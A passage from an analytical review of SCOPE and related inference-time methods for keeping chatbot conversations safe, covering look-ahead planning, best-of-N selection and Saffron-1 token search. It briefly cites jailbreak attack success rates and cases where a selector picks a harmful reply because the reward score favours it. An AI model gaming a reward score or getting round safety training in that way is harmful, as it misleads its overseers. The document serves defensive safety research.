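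The deep ensemble nevertheless did better overall than the mixture density network when the reward was harmlessness, and the two differed little when the reward was the length of the user's messages. Chen and colleagues suspect that the mixture density network was harder to train. Two features of SCOPE may also have helped the ensemble.

With a linear harm score, the score of the average point equals the average of the scores, so averaging doesn't distort the expected harm. If the harm scores in the vaping example are on this raw scale, the point 30% of the way to drugs scores 0.254, which equals the expected harm of reply B. Averaging causes problems one turn later, when the next prediction has to start from the average point, which doesn't correspond to any real conversation.

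Second, the printed algorithm draws a user answer only when it first tries a reply, then reuses that answer in later rollouts through the same reply. Each candidate's value therefore rests on a single draw for the user's next message. That draw is close to the average with an ensemble, but is one particular answer with a mixture density network. In the vaping example, if the user's next message were the only difference between A and B, both draws would be harmless 66.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.70) and both harmful 1.5% of the time, so the planner would score A and B equally in 68% of searches. It would score the wrong reply higher in another 3.5%.

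GDP-Zero avoids this problem by storing only the sequence of moves in its tree. Yu and colleagues feared that one improbable answer stored there would distort every rollout below it. When a rollout passes through a move, GDP-Zero writes new messages for it until it has a small stock (three in most tests), then draws from that stock. In tests that removed parts of the system one by one, this resampling contributed more to persuasiveness than any other part. SCOPE could do the same with little added computing time, since its networks can draw a new answer in a fraction of a second.

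### When planning with vectors gives the same answer

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, planning in semantic space picks the same reply as planning with the text itself. The planning problem in semantic space is the original equation with vectors in place of texts. The proposition is that a reply solves the original problem if and only if its vector solves this one. It makes these assumptions:

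- The embedding *f* is bijective: every conversation has its own point, and every point belongs to a conversation.
- The transition model is exact, so each step between points has the same probability as the corresponding step between conversations.
- The reward model is exact in the same sense.

The proof is short because the assumptions nearly imply the result. If every conversation has its own point, and all the probabilities and rewards stay the same, then the second problem is the first with its states renamed. Replacing *T*, *R* and *V* with their counterparts changes none of the numbers, so the same candidate ranks first.

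In practice, none of the assumptions holds exactly. Meta trained Llama Guard 2 to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones, so training did little to make it preserve details that don't affect safety. If two quite different messages end up at almost the same point, SCOPE has to predict almost the same future for both. The networks can also predict points that no text would produce. Chen and colleagues accept that a perfect model may be impossible because of noise in the data, imperfect training and information lost in the embedding. The proposition shows what SCOPE is approximating but gives no limit on the error.

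*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in a similar transition model, EmbedPlan, on nine kinds of planning puzzle, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck and plane. EmbedPlan also predicts the next vector from the vectors of the current state and the action. The rules of a puzzle determine what happens next, so the researchers could check every prediction. When the model had trained on other steps of the same puzzles, the correct next state was among its top 5 choices out of 128 in 99.7% of cases. This fell to 54.6% for new puzzles of a familiar kind and 6.6% for unfamiliar kinds. Guessing would give 3.9%.

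They also measured what happens when the model's predictions become the input for the next step, as in a SCOPE rollout. On the car-ferry puzzle, the model's first choice was correct 95.3% of the time when it received the true state at each step, but 68.3% when it received its own raw predictions. On the package puzzle, the figure fell from 74.9% to 40.0%. Replacing each prediction with the nearest real state before the next step brought the two figures back up to 94.2% and 69.0%.

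In chat, SCOPE only needs to judge roughly how harmful the next conversation will be, not identify it exactly. But it has no step for correcting its predictions, and Chen and colleagues report prediction quality only for single steps, not chains of them. A developer could add a correction step that replaces each predicted point with the nearest one from a stock of real conversations.

Chen and colleagues are only partly right that SCOPE can make up for errors in its models by running far more rollouts than ordinary MCTS. More rollouts reduce the noise from having too few samples, but they can't correct a transition model that is wrong in the same direction every time, because the average then settles on the wrong value.

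### How many rollouts fit into the time available?

Chen and colleagues timed single rollouts with a search depth of six turns. The last three columns below show the available time divided by their average rollout times.

| Method | Time per rollout | Rollouts in 1 s | Rollouts in 3 s | Rollouts in 70 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 0.18 s | 5.6 | 17 | 389 |
| Ordinary MCTS | 16.63 s | 0.06 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
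| 1-step greedy | 2.46 s | – | – | – |

A SCOPE rollout is about 92 times faster than an ordinary one. Six turns in 16.63 seconds is about 2.8 seconds per turn, close to the 2.46 seconds that 1-step greedy needs to look one turn ahead.

The claim that SCOPE plans 70 times faster comes from comparing 1 second of SCOPE with 70 seconds of ordinary MCTS. Ordinary MCTS completes about four rollouts in 70 seconds, so it typically stops before trying all five candidate replies. With a 3-second limit, it would not finish an average rollout. It would need almost five minutes to complete 17 rollouts, the number SCOPE completes in 3 seconds. Ordinary MCTS did poorly in these comparisons, but they provide little evidence of how well it would do with enough time.

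Seventeen rollouts is also a small number. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), systems that search for solutions to math problems typically use 16 to 128 rollouts, and those that plan actions for autonomous agents use 20 to 50. Wei and colleagues also conclude that tree search works best when the program can reliably check the final result, for example by running a piece of code. In a chat, the only check is the guard model's score, and a noisy score takes more rollouts to average out. For the question about love at first sight, SCOPE's best two candidates had values of −0.12 and −0.13, a difference that could easily be due to chance after so few rollouts.

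These counts assume that the rollouts run one after another, as in the printed algorithm. Running them in batches could fit in more. Each rollout could apparently also be made faster. Shlomi and colleagues report 0.17 milliseconds per predicted step, about a thousandth of the time SCOPE needs for a six-turn rollout, though their figure excludes the time to compute the embeddings.

In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep LLMs out of the rollouts in a simpler way. Their planner helps a user find a product or film by asking questions, and it simulates each answer by looking up the properties of the items still under consideration. The planner runs 50 rollouts per turn in the main experiments, and running more would not add any LLM calls. The lookup works only because the user's possible answers are known in advance, which is not the case in open conversation.

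SCOPE may spend part of its time learning during the search. Chen and colleagues store the rewards of past rollouts and reuse them to prevent "catastrophic forgetting" in *Q*, which happens when a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. This suggests that SCOPE estimates *Q* with a small neural network rather than a table of averages. Such a network could apply what it learns about one candidate to others with similar vectors, which would help when each candidate gets only three or four rollouts.

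It would not make the tree deeper. A candidate's first rollout adds one new state with five possible follow-up replies. The next five rollouts through that candidate each try a different follow-up. The seventh is the first that can use the selection formula to choose a follow-up that has done well. With 17 rollouts and five candidates, at most two candidates can reach a seventh rollout, and often none will.

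For most candidates, all the simulated replies after the first are random draws. The planning equation assumes that the chatbot will keep choosing well, but SCOPE's estimates after 3 seconds are closer to what would happen if it chose at random from the next turn on. Because SCOPE actually plans again at every turn, it will tend to overestimate the harm from raising a risky subject when a careful follow-up could defuse it, and it may pick a blander reply instead.

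## Did look-ahead make conversations less harmful in the direct test?

Look-ahead made conversations less harmful, as scored by the guard model Llama Guard 2. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, conversations ended with a better harmfulness reward when SCOPE chose the replies than when any other tested method did. But Llama Guard 2 was the only measure of harm, and SCOPE had used it to plan. The prompts and simulated users also differed from normal use in ways that make it hard to apply the result to real chatbots.

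### How the experiment worked

Each conversation began with a stored opening message. Chen and colleagues took 100 openings from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied the training data for SCOPE's transition model. They took another 100 from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations between people.

At each turn, Llama 3.1 8B drafted five candidate replies, and the method under test picked one. The paper's list of prompts names the slightly older Llama 3 8B instead. Another LLM, Mistral-Nemo, then wrote the user's answer. After five turns, Llama Guard 2 scored the final conversation. Each method had five trials with different random seeds, so 200 openings would give 1,000 conversations per method. The caption of the main chart mentions only 100 openings, so the chart may cover half of them.

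The test compared SCOPE with four other methods: random choice, 0-step greedy, 1-step greedy and ordinary MCTS. Llama 3 8B simulated the user during planning for 1-step greedy and ordinary MCTS.

### The scores

SCOPE came out ahead of all four within 3 seconds of planning per turn. Its reward rose when it had slightly more time, whereas a few extra seconds made no difference to ordinary MCTS. Chen and colleagues present most of these results as charts, but they give figures for the DailyDialog openings, each as a difference from random choice:

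| Method | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|
| 1-step greedy | −11 ± 14.5 |
| 0-step greedy | 18 ± 7.9 |
| SCOPE, 2 seconds | 29 ± 7 |
| SCOPE, 2.5 seconds | 35 ± 3.9 |
| SCOPE, 3 seconds | 41 ± 5.1 |

A higher harmfulness score means a less harmful conversation, despite the name. DailyDialog is the harder half of the test for SCOPE because SCOPE's transition model was trained on a different dataset.

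The table doesn't define the ± figures, which matters for the smaller gaps. If they are standard errors, the usual measure of how far an average could be off by chance, then SCOPE's lead over 0-step greedy after 3 seconds is 23, with a standard error of √(5.1² + 7.9²), or about 9.4. That is almost two and a half standard errors, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. After 2 seconds the lead is only 11, with a standard error of 10.6, so it could easily be luck. If the ± figures are instead standard deviations across the five trials, the standard errors are less than half as large, and even the 2-second lead looks fairly solid. Both calculations treat the two methods' errors as independent, which is probably too cautious because both gains use the same random baseline.

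Although 1-step greedy looks further ahead than 0-step greedy, its average was 29 points lower and indistinguishable from that of random choice. The margin of error is wide, so the gap may be partly chance. Another plausible reason is that 0-step greedy judges text the chatbot has written, while 1-step greedy adds simulated answers that may have little to do with what the user writes next. If the simulator is poor, those answers only add noise.

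SCOPE's gain was still growing at 3 seconds, when a search has completed about 17 rollouts, up from 11 at 2 seconds. More time or faster code might increase the gain further.

These numbers can't be converted into a rate of harmful replies. The table gives no unit, and 41 is far larger than the differences between the individual scores that Chen and colleagues print elsewhere. For example, the averages that 1-step greedy gave the five candidates for the question about love at first sight span only about 6 points. The table's figures may be sums over many conversations, or they may be on another scale.

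Even with a known unit, an average gain doesn't show whether fewer conversations are unsafe. For example, a raw safety score might be above zero when the guard model rates a conversation as more likely safe than unsafe. If 100 conversations all rose from 6.0 to 6.4, the average would rise by 0.4, but the guard model would already have labelled them all safe. If 95 stayed the same and five rose from −4 to 4, the average would also rise by 0.4, but five conversations would change from unsafe to safe. The first case is a real possibility because most everyday conversations are harmless to begin with. A simple count of the conversations Llama Guard 2 labels unsafe under each method would show whether look-ahead reduced that number.

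### Does the gain come from looking further ahead?

SCOPE differs from the greedy methods in several ways, so its lead alone doesn't prove that the later turns matter. A better test is an ablation, which changes or removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Chen and colleagues varied only SCOPE's search depth. Shallow searches did poorly, and results generally improved with depth up to about four turns, then leveled off.

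This is the paper's best evidence for look-ahead itself. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, in short chats with Mistral-Nemo, planning over several predicted turns leads to conversations that Llama Guard 2 rates as less harmful than those produced by planning over very few.

Chen and colleagues take the leveling off to mean that SCOPE doesn't have to search very deeply to judge a reply. But it may simply be because the test conversations were short. Each had only five turns, and four remain before the second reply, so a four-turn search reaches the end of the conversation from every turn except the first. A deeper search simulates turns that will never happen. In a chat of thirty turns, the best depth could be greater if the predictions stay accurate for that long. Shlomi and colleagues' puzzle experiments, in which errors built up from step to step, are a reason to doubt that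 they would.

A second ablation compared the two kinds of transition model, a deep ensemble and a mixture density network. The deep ensemble did better on harmfulness, but this was hard to foresee from accuracy on stored conversations, where its predictions were biased and the mixture density network's were more scattered. Chen and colleagues warn that predicting single steps accurately doesn't necessarily mean the whole system will perform well, especially if live conversations differ from the training data. Developers therefore have to test whole conversations to find out whether the planner works.

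Both kinds of model predicted the chatbot's replies better than the human's answers, since people's answers vary more. That is unfortunate for a safety planner, because in a case like the vaping example, the outcome depends on the human's answer.

### Five replies about love at first sight

The candidate replies to the question about love at first sight show how much the judgments of SCOPE and 1-step greedy can differ. Four of the five, in shortened form, were:

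| Candidate reply | SCOPE | 1-step greedy |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible to feel a "strong, intense connection" immediately | −0.30 | −0.2 |
| It is romantic, but getting to know someone is important too | −0.13 | −1.14 |
| A romantic idea, but never experienced it; what about you? | −0.14 | 5.0 |
| A romantic notion, but get to know someone before judging | −0.12 | 2.7 |

The fifth reply mentioned an "emotional or physical connection". 1-step greedy gave it a score of 4.1, while Chen and colleagues count it among the replies that SCOPE rated low.

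The second and fourth replies in the table give nearly the same advice. SCOPE's values for them differ by 0.01, about 6% of the range of its values in the table. 1-step greedy's values differ by 3.84, or 63% of its range. 1-step greedy averages only five simulated answers per candidate, so one strange answer can shift its estimate a lot. This fits its poor result on DailyDialog. SCOPE has an advantage here because it runs more simulations and starts its search from similar points when two replies have similar meanings.

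Consistent values can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that short-sighted methods can't recognize that hints of intimacy may lead to harmful conversations. Their table only partly supports this. 1-step greedy also ranked the "strong, intense connection" low, at second to last, but it ranked the "physical connection" second from the top.

The example also has no outcome to compare the values with. To check SCOPE's forecast, someone would have to continue the conversation many times from each of the five replies and count how often it became sexual or otherwise unsafe. If that happened equally often after all five, SCOPE would have rejected a harmless answer because of a pattern in its training data.

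### The same guard model plans and judges

If Llama Guard 2 wrongly classifies some kind of text as safe, SCOPE may steer towards that text because it scores well, and the final score will count the mistake as a success.

The comparison is still useful. SCOPE did better than the two greedy methods and ordinary MCTS, which also choose by this score and so can also benefit from the guard model's mistakes. But a method that is better at raising the score gets more false gains from those mistakes, as well as more real ones.

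Suppose that half of the variation in conversations' scores comes from real differences in harm and half from unrelated mistakes, and that both follow a bell curve. Then, on average, half of any gain from choosing by the score is real. If this held for DailyDialog, SCOPE's lead of 23 points over 0-step greedy would shrink to about 12 under a perfect judge. The lead could disappear altogether if the guard model makes most of its mistakes in the unusual conversations that a search is most likely to find.

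The easiest check would be to score the same conversations with a second guard model, preferably from another developer, since Llama Guard 3 may miss some of the same harms as its predecessor. Human ratings would be better still, because they could show whether people notice a difference. Chen and colleagues report neither for harmfulness. They did separately check their other reward, the length of the user's messages, by counting the user's questions.

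The score also covers both sides of the conversation, so it can improve when Mistral-Nemo writes milder messages, even if the chatbot's replies are as harmful as before. Chen and colleagues justify the harmfulness reward partly by citing regulators' interest in chatbots that people of different ages use. A regulator may well want to know how much of the improvement came from the chatbot's replies. A guard model could measure this by scoring those replies separately in the existing transcripts.

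### A chatbot with orders to continue

Unusually for a safety experiment, the chatbot's prompt told Llama to act as a friend and continue the conversation "even if the topic is unsafe, harmful, or illegal". It also told Llama to avoid unnecessary warnings and explanations.

Such a prompt probably produces more harmful candidates, which gives a selector more to avoid and makes differences between the methods easier to measure. But a developer who ran a tree search before every reply to improve safety probably wouldn't use it. With an ordinary prompt, Llama would presumably refuse or change the subject more often. If its five drafts were all harmless and led to similar conversations, SCOPE would have little to improve.

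The obvious control is to repeat the experiment with an ordinary prompt. Another useful test would compare SCOPE under the original prompt with random choice under a prompt that asks for safe replies. If one sentence in the prompt reduced harm as much as the search did, the search would be hard to justify for everyday chats. The published results can't rule this out, because every method used candidates from the same permissive prompt.

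The simulated user, however, had no malicious goal, whereas the one in Guo and colleagues' study had a hidden one. Mistral-Nemo, which played the user, was prompted to behave like a human chatting with a companion or friend, to keep its answers short, and optionally to ask questions.

Chen and colleagues don't report testing SCOPE on an adversarial benchmark, a standard set of deliberate attempts to get harmful answers. Its gain in friendly chats is weak evidence of how it would do on one, because the planner has less influence over a conversation with a determined user.

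### Planning for the wrong user

The two methods that simulated the user in text were also at a disadvantage because they planned with Llama 3 8B in the role of the human but were tested with Mistral-Nemo. Chen and colleagues chose Mistral-Nemo because it lacks moderation and so can write the full range of things a person might. Llama 3 8B is more cautious and may rarely write anything harmful, even in the role of a human. Both models had the same prompt for this role, so the difference between planning and testing came from the models.

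The vaping example shows how this could mislead a planner. After reply B, the user turned to drugs 30% of the time. Suppose a moderated simulator does so only 3% of the time. Since 1-step greedy draws five answers per candidate, there is an 86% chance that all five after reply B are harmless, compared with 17% for an accurate simulator. So the moderated simulator would usually give 1-step greedy no sign that B is the riskier reply.

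Chen and colleagues reasonably defend the mismatch as realistic, because no developer can simulate real users perfectly. SCOPE also had a mismatch, because its transition model had learned from real people and not from Mistral-Nemo. Ling and colleagues, whose planner helps users find products and films, also deliberately plan with a different simulator from the one they use for evaluation. Using the same simulator for both would make the results look better than they should.

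Any simulator will be imperfect, but a developer can choose one that isn't too polite. The experiment lacks a control in which a third, unmoderated LLM plays the user during planning and Mistral-Nemo plays the user in the test. This would keep planning and testing separate without leaving out the messages that the planner needs to anticipate. If 1-step greedy then overtook 0-step greedy, the original simulator would mostly explain 1-step greedy's poor result.

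Chen and colleagues argue that only the ranking of the candidates matters, which explains how SCOPE could win with imperfect forecasts. But the objections about the judge remain, because a guard model that ranks two conversations in the wrong order will favor the wrong choice both during planning and in the final score.

Ordinary MCTS had the wrong simulator and too little time to try every candidate, so its choices were hardly better informed than random ones. This matters to a developer who needs an answer within seconds, but it doesn't show whether simulated text predicts harm better than SCOPE's vectors do.

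An experiment without a time limit could answer that. At the average speed Chen and colleagues measured, 50 rollouts of ordinary MCTS take about 14 minutes. Five turns for each of the 100 DailyDialog openings would take about 115 hours, and the researchers could divide the work among several machines. If ordinary MCTS clearly beat SCOPE, the gap would show how much worse planning with vectors makes the results. If it didn't, the case for SCOPE would be much stronger than it is now.

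SCOPE may have used more time per reply than 0-step greedy. After the chatbot had drafted five candidates, SCOPE spent up to 3 seconds planning, whereas 0-step greedy only had to score them. A developer could instead use those 3 seconds to draft and score more candidates. Comparing the two approaches with equal total time would show whether the time is better spent on look-ahead or on more candidates.

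### Later work on the same idea

It is unclear whether another group has reproduced the harmfulness result. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) presented the method in *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space* at a workshop on human-AI alignment, and another workshop version appeared as *SCOPE*, but neither is an independent test.

Researchers have continued to develop look-ahead for conversations, but often to reach a goal rather than to avoid harm. *Planning with Diffusion Models for Target-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2025) also uses MCTS and replaces the usual simulation. In each rollout, a diffusion model, a type of generator best known for making images, produces the rest of the conversation's path, including its states and the system's actions. The search then updates its estimates using the reward for the complete path. *Preference Tree Optimization*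 (2026), which cites SCOPE, applies look-ahead simulations to goal-oriented dialogue. Conversations with a goal suit this kind of research because it is often easier to check whether the user bought, found or agreed to something than whether a conversation did any harm.

Chen and colleagues have released their code and the 200 conversation openings, so another group could rerun the experiment with an ordinary prompt, a less cautious simulator and a second guard model without rebuilding SCOPE.

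## Is it enough to pick or search for the safest single reply?

Picking the safest single reply is enough when the harm is visible in the reply itself or when the user will continue the same way whatever the chatbot writes, but not when a harmless-looking reply changes what the user does next. In both cases, the selector can choose only from the replies the chatbot has drafted, and looking further ahead doesn't add new ones.

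### Best-of-N selection

The standard way to pick a single reply is best-of-N selection. The chatbot drafts *N* replies, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees the reply with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model. SCOPE's 0-step greedy baseline is best-of-5 selection with a guard model as the scorer.

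*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports more than 90% safe replies with 10 drafts, compared with 60% for an earlier method called Safe RLHF. The extra drafts may explain only part of that gap, because the chatbot that wrote them had also received a new kind of safety training.

More drafts help only if at least one of them is safe. If each draft is harmful with probability *p*, and the drafts are independent, then all *N* are harmful with probability *p*^*N*:

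| Chance that one draft is harmful | All 5 harmful | All 32 harmful | All 256 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |

Look-ahead over the same drafts has the same limit, because the planning equation also takes its maximum over the candidates. If all five drafts contain instructions for making a weapon, forecasting five turns ahead can only identify the one that is predicted to lead to the least harm afterward.

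A developer can avoid this by adding a fixed refusal to the candidates, so that at least one is always safe. But a selector that ranks candidates only by safety may then choose the refusal for harmless questions too.

### Real drafts are often alike

The table is too optimistic, because some requests are much riskier than others. Suppose that half of all requests lead to a harmful draft 90% of the time and the other half only 10%. The average risk per draft is still 50%, but all five drafts are harmful for about 30% of requests instead of 3%.

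In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much replies to the same request vary. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and labeled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. When each model replied five times to each prompt at the most random setting he tried, the labels differed for only 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model.

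Llama 3.1 8B has the highest figure. It belongs to the Llama 3 family, as does the model that drafted SCOPE's candidates. Across all of Larsen's settings, it refused 79.3% of the time, and its five replies agreed for 76% of prompts. If every prompt had the same 79.3% chance of a refusal, all five would agree for only about 31% of prompts.

More randomness makes replies more varied. With the randomness turned off, Llama's label changed for only 5.1% of prompts. But Larsen warns that very random replies may seem safer only because they are less coherent. Even SCOPE's diverse beam search could produce drafts that are worded differently but all comply.

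Extra drafts therefore help most with requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. They are unnecessary when it reliably refuses and help little when it reliably complies. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found that 89% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable.

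### A safe draft can still lose

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested a much bigger pool, drawing 256 replies from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 714 adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 3 filtered out replies it flagged as unsafe, and a separate reward model picked the best of the rest. Another classifier then checked whether the chosen reply was actually harmful.

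With all 256 drafts, 1.6% of the cases where at least one draft passed the filter had no safe reply to choose. If the drafts were independent and equally risky, this share would be practically zero, because only 9.1% of the replies that passed the filter were harmful when the model wrote a single draft.

More often, a safe reply was available but a harmful one scored higher. This happened in 11.7% of cases with one reward model and 5.3% with another, even though the drafts and the filter were the same. With a pool this large, recognizing a safe reply was a bigger problem than producing one. Going from 1 draft to 256 raised the share of harmful choices from 9.1% to 13.4% with the first reward model, an example of over-optimisation. With the second, the share fell to 6.8%.

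These figures apply to a system that filters for safety and then ranks by something else. A selector that ranks by the safety score alone would make different mistakes but would still depend on the scorer. A planner depends on the scorer too, and its forecasts can also be wrong.

### Searching inside a reply

The candidate pool is less limiting if a program scores the drafts while the LLM is still writing them and continues only the best. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) contrasts best-of-N, which ranks complete replies, with an earlier method called ARGS, which uses the reward to choose each token.

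Suppose a reply turns out safe only if the model picks a certain word at one point, and the model picks that word 10% of the time. If it writes five complete drafts, there is only a 41% chance that at least one will include the word there. A search that compares the likely next words at that point will find it, provided the scorer can already predict that it leads to a safe reply.

The difficulty is the number of scores this requires. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N with two kinds of search inside a reply. One, beam search, keeps a fixed number of unfinished versions at each step. The other is a form of Monte Carlo tree search over pieces of text, with no simulated user. Both searches need a process reward model, which scores unfinished text.

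If a beam search keeps 32 versions of a reply and considers 20 next tokens for each (an invented but plausible number), it needs 640 scores for every token it adds. A 32-token reply then needs 20,480 scores, while best-of-32 needs 32. Each score requires a pass through a guard model, so the search takes a lot of compute even with Llama Guard 3 1B, which is much smaller than the chatbot.

As a result, both searches did worse than best-of-N for the same amount of computing. At around 90 trillion operations, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against tree search. Qiu and colleagues mostly blame the amount of computing that scoring takes. They add that harmful requests have no single correct answer, so a search can't use the most common answer as a check, as it can in math.

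When beam search considered four continuations of each version instead of two, the attack success rate fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but the computing more than doubled. When tree search looked two steps further ahead in the text, the rate fell only from 90.6% to 87.5%. All four rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test had 32 prompts. If so, the improvement for tree search came from a single prompt.

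In their survey, Wei and colleagues similarly find that tree search usually brings only marginal gains on open-ended writing, and that re-ranking finished drafts is often preferable when evaluation takes up most of the computing.

### How Saffron-1 reduces the cost

Saffron-1 replaces the process reward model with one that scores every possible next token in a single pass. An ordinary reward model *R* reads the text so far, *s*, with one possible next token, *a*, added, and returns one number, *R*(*sa*). The new model *M* reads only *s* and returns a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for token *a* is a prediction of what *R* would have returned:

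$$M(s)_a \approx R(sa)$$

In the example above, the search now needs 32 passes per token instead of 640, or 1,024 for the whole reply. This is still more than the 32 that best-of-32 needs, but the search gets feedback at every token.

Qiu and colleagues built *M* by training Llama Guard 3 1B further. The obvious way would be to compute the correct score for every plausible next token, but that would need all the expensive passes that they wanted to avoid. They instead took existing conversations, cut them off after each token, and trained *M* only on the token that really came next:

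$$\mathcal{L} = \bigl(M(s)_a - R(sa)\bigr)^2$$

A text of 100 tokens gives 99 such examples. The full dataset has 4 million scores. Most of the predictions were within 1 point of the guard model's own score, on a scale from about −10 to 10.

Some tokens, such as those in other languages, never appear in the training conversations, so *M*'s predictions for them can be arbitrary. Saffron-1 gives these tokens a score of minus infinity so that it never picks them. It also considers only the most likely next tokens, which together make up about 80% of the probability. These rules keep the text readable and the scores reliable, but they also limit the search to a pool of tokens. If every safe continuation starts with a token outside that pool, Saffron-1 can't find one.

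Finally, Saffron-1 saves the computations for shared beginnings. If two versions have the same first 15 tokens, the program processes those tokens only once. Qiu and colleagues let best-of-N reuse computations in the same way in their main comparison of how much computing each method uses.

### What the Saffron-1 experiment found

The chatbot was Llama 3 8B, and Llama Guard 3 1B supplied the safety scores. Qiu and colleagues used two collections of harmful requests and one well-known type of jailbreak, an attack meant to get around a chatbot's safety training. Every method wrote at most 32 tokens per reply and had about as much computing as best-of-32. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

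| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Of the 200 prompts in Ai2 Refusals, the attack succeeded on about 57 against best-of-N and 35 against Saffron-1. Saffron-1 also brought the attack's success rate down to about 40% with less than a third of the computing that the strongest alternative needed.

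The best-of-N row is further evidence that drafts are alike. If every draft on HEx-PHI had an independent 89.7% chance of being harmful, all 32 would be harmful only 3% of the time, but the attack succeeded 58.2% of the time. Nearly every draft was probably harmful for some prompts, and for others the small guard model may have picked a harmful draft when a safe one was available. The results don't separate the two explanations.

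Attacks on Saffron-1 succeeded less often as it searched more widely. On HEx-PHI, the success rate fell from 82.7% when it kept one version of the reply to 55.8% with eight and 38.2% with 32. With 64, the widest search, 33.6% of attacks still succeeded.

The 32-token limit, about two dozen words, makes these results hard to apply to real replies. That is enough text to show whether a chatbot starts to refuse, but not whether a long answer stays safe. Qiu and colleagues also don't name the judge used to decide whether an attack succeeded. If it was the guard model that guided the search, the figures share the weakness of SCOPE's evaluation, which used one model for both planning and judging.

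Other methods besides Saffron-1 can reduce the computation this kind of search needs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* mentions FaRMA, a 2025 method that also cuts the number of reward-model calls. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) adds a second, safety-trained model that influences the chatbot's choice of words. Keeping one version of the reply, with no judge, achieved about 80% of the safety gain and took roughly twice the usual computation. Keeping three versions and using an LLM as a judge achieved the full gain but took about five times the usual computation.

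A developer can also stop before finding the safest reply. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes SafeThink, which checks a model's partial reasoning against a minimum safety score rather than maximizing the score, because the safest text may be overcautious and less useful. The same idea would reduce the computation best-of-N needs. If the chatbot shows the first draft that passes, it needs two drafts on average when half are harmful, and ten when 90% are.

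### When is the safest reply also the best plan?

None of these methods predicts what the user will write next. Whether that matters depends on two quantities for each candidate reply *a*: *r*(*a*), the reward for the reply itself, and *W*(*a*), the average discounted reward from everything that follows, including the user's answer. Best-of-N picks the reply with the highest *r*(*a*), while planning picks the one with the highest *r*(*a*) + *W*(*a*).

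Suppose that reply B looks safer than reply A. Planning will still choose B as long as

$$r(B) - r(A) > W(A) - W(B)$$

In other words, B's advantage now has to be larger than its disadvantage later.

For example, suppose reply A has a harm score of 0.05 and an expected later harm of 0.06, while reply B has a harm score of 0.02 and an expected later harm of 0.25. Best-of-N picks B because its harm score is lower. But B is only 0.03 better now and 0.19 worse later, so planning picks A. If A's harm score were 0.30, B would be 0.28 better now, and both methods would pick B.

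The two methods should agree in two common situations:

- **The harm is in the reply.** If one draft contains working instructions for a weapon and another declines to give them, the difference in *r* is so large that the future will rarely outweigh it.
- **The reply doesn't affect what follows.** With a determined user, or in a conversation that is about to end, *W* is the same for every draft and drops out of the comparison.

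They should disagree when the drafts are about equally acceptable but lead to different conversations, as in the vaping example. Emotional dependence may be another case. A reply that comforts a lonely person and one that also encourages them to call a friend may both look harmless but could lead to very different habits over a month. To tell these replies apart, a planner would need a reward that measures dependence and a horizon much longer than five turns.

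The case for look-ahead is less clear when a user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking steps, as in the study by Guo and colleagues, because a system can often catch these requests without looking ahead. If the guard model reads the whole conversation, it may recognize the last step as part of a dangerous plan, and best-of-N can then pick a draft that withholds that step. Look-ahead helps only if the system has to catch the plan sooner, for example because the first two steps already give the user most of what they need.

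Even when *W* differs between drafts, the planner has to estimate it accurately enough to detect the difference. In the example above, forecasts that are often wrong by 0.3 would hide a true difference of 0.19, and best-of-N could do better because it adds no forecasting errors. SCOPE's lead over 0-step greedy suggests that its forecasts were useful in short, friendly chats, at least as measured by the guard model.

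Developers could test how often this matters for their own users. They could run both methods on the same drafts, note the turns where the choices differ, and simulate how the conversation continues from each reply. If the choices rarely differ, or the conversations turn out equally safe, best-of-N would be enough, and it is much simpler.

### What do deployed assistants use?

Most published safety work relies on training. Qiu and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek as examples of developers teaching a model to behave safely before release. Wachi and colleagues note that LLM systems often use separate filters or moderation models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, to classify prompts and responses. A developer who gives Llama Guard the whole conversation already has the backward-looking check described above.

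Wachi and colleagues also say that a typical pipeline drafts several replies, filters them for safety and ranks the rest. They don't say which products work this way, so we can't tell from their description what any particular assistant was running in 2026.

None of these papers describes a deployed assistant that searches across turns to avoid harm. Chen and colleagues argue that SCOPE is fast enough for real-time conversation, but they tested it only with simulated users. Wei and colleagues' practical guide to setting up tree search covers math, code, document retrieval and autonomous agents, but not open conversation. Companies don't have to publish how they select replies, so the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that nobody does it.

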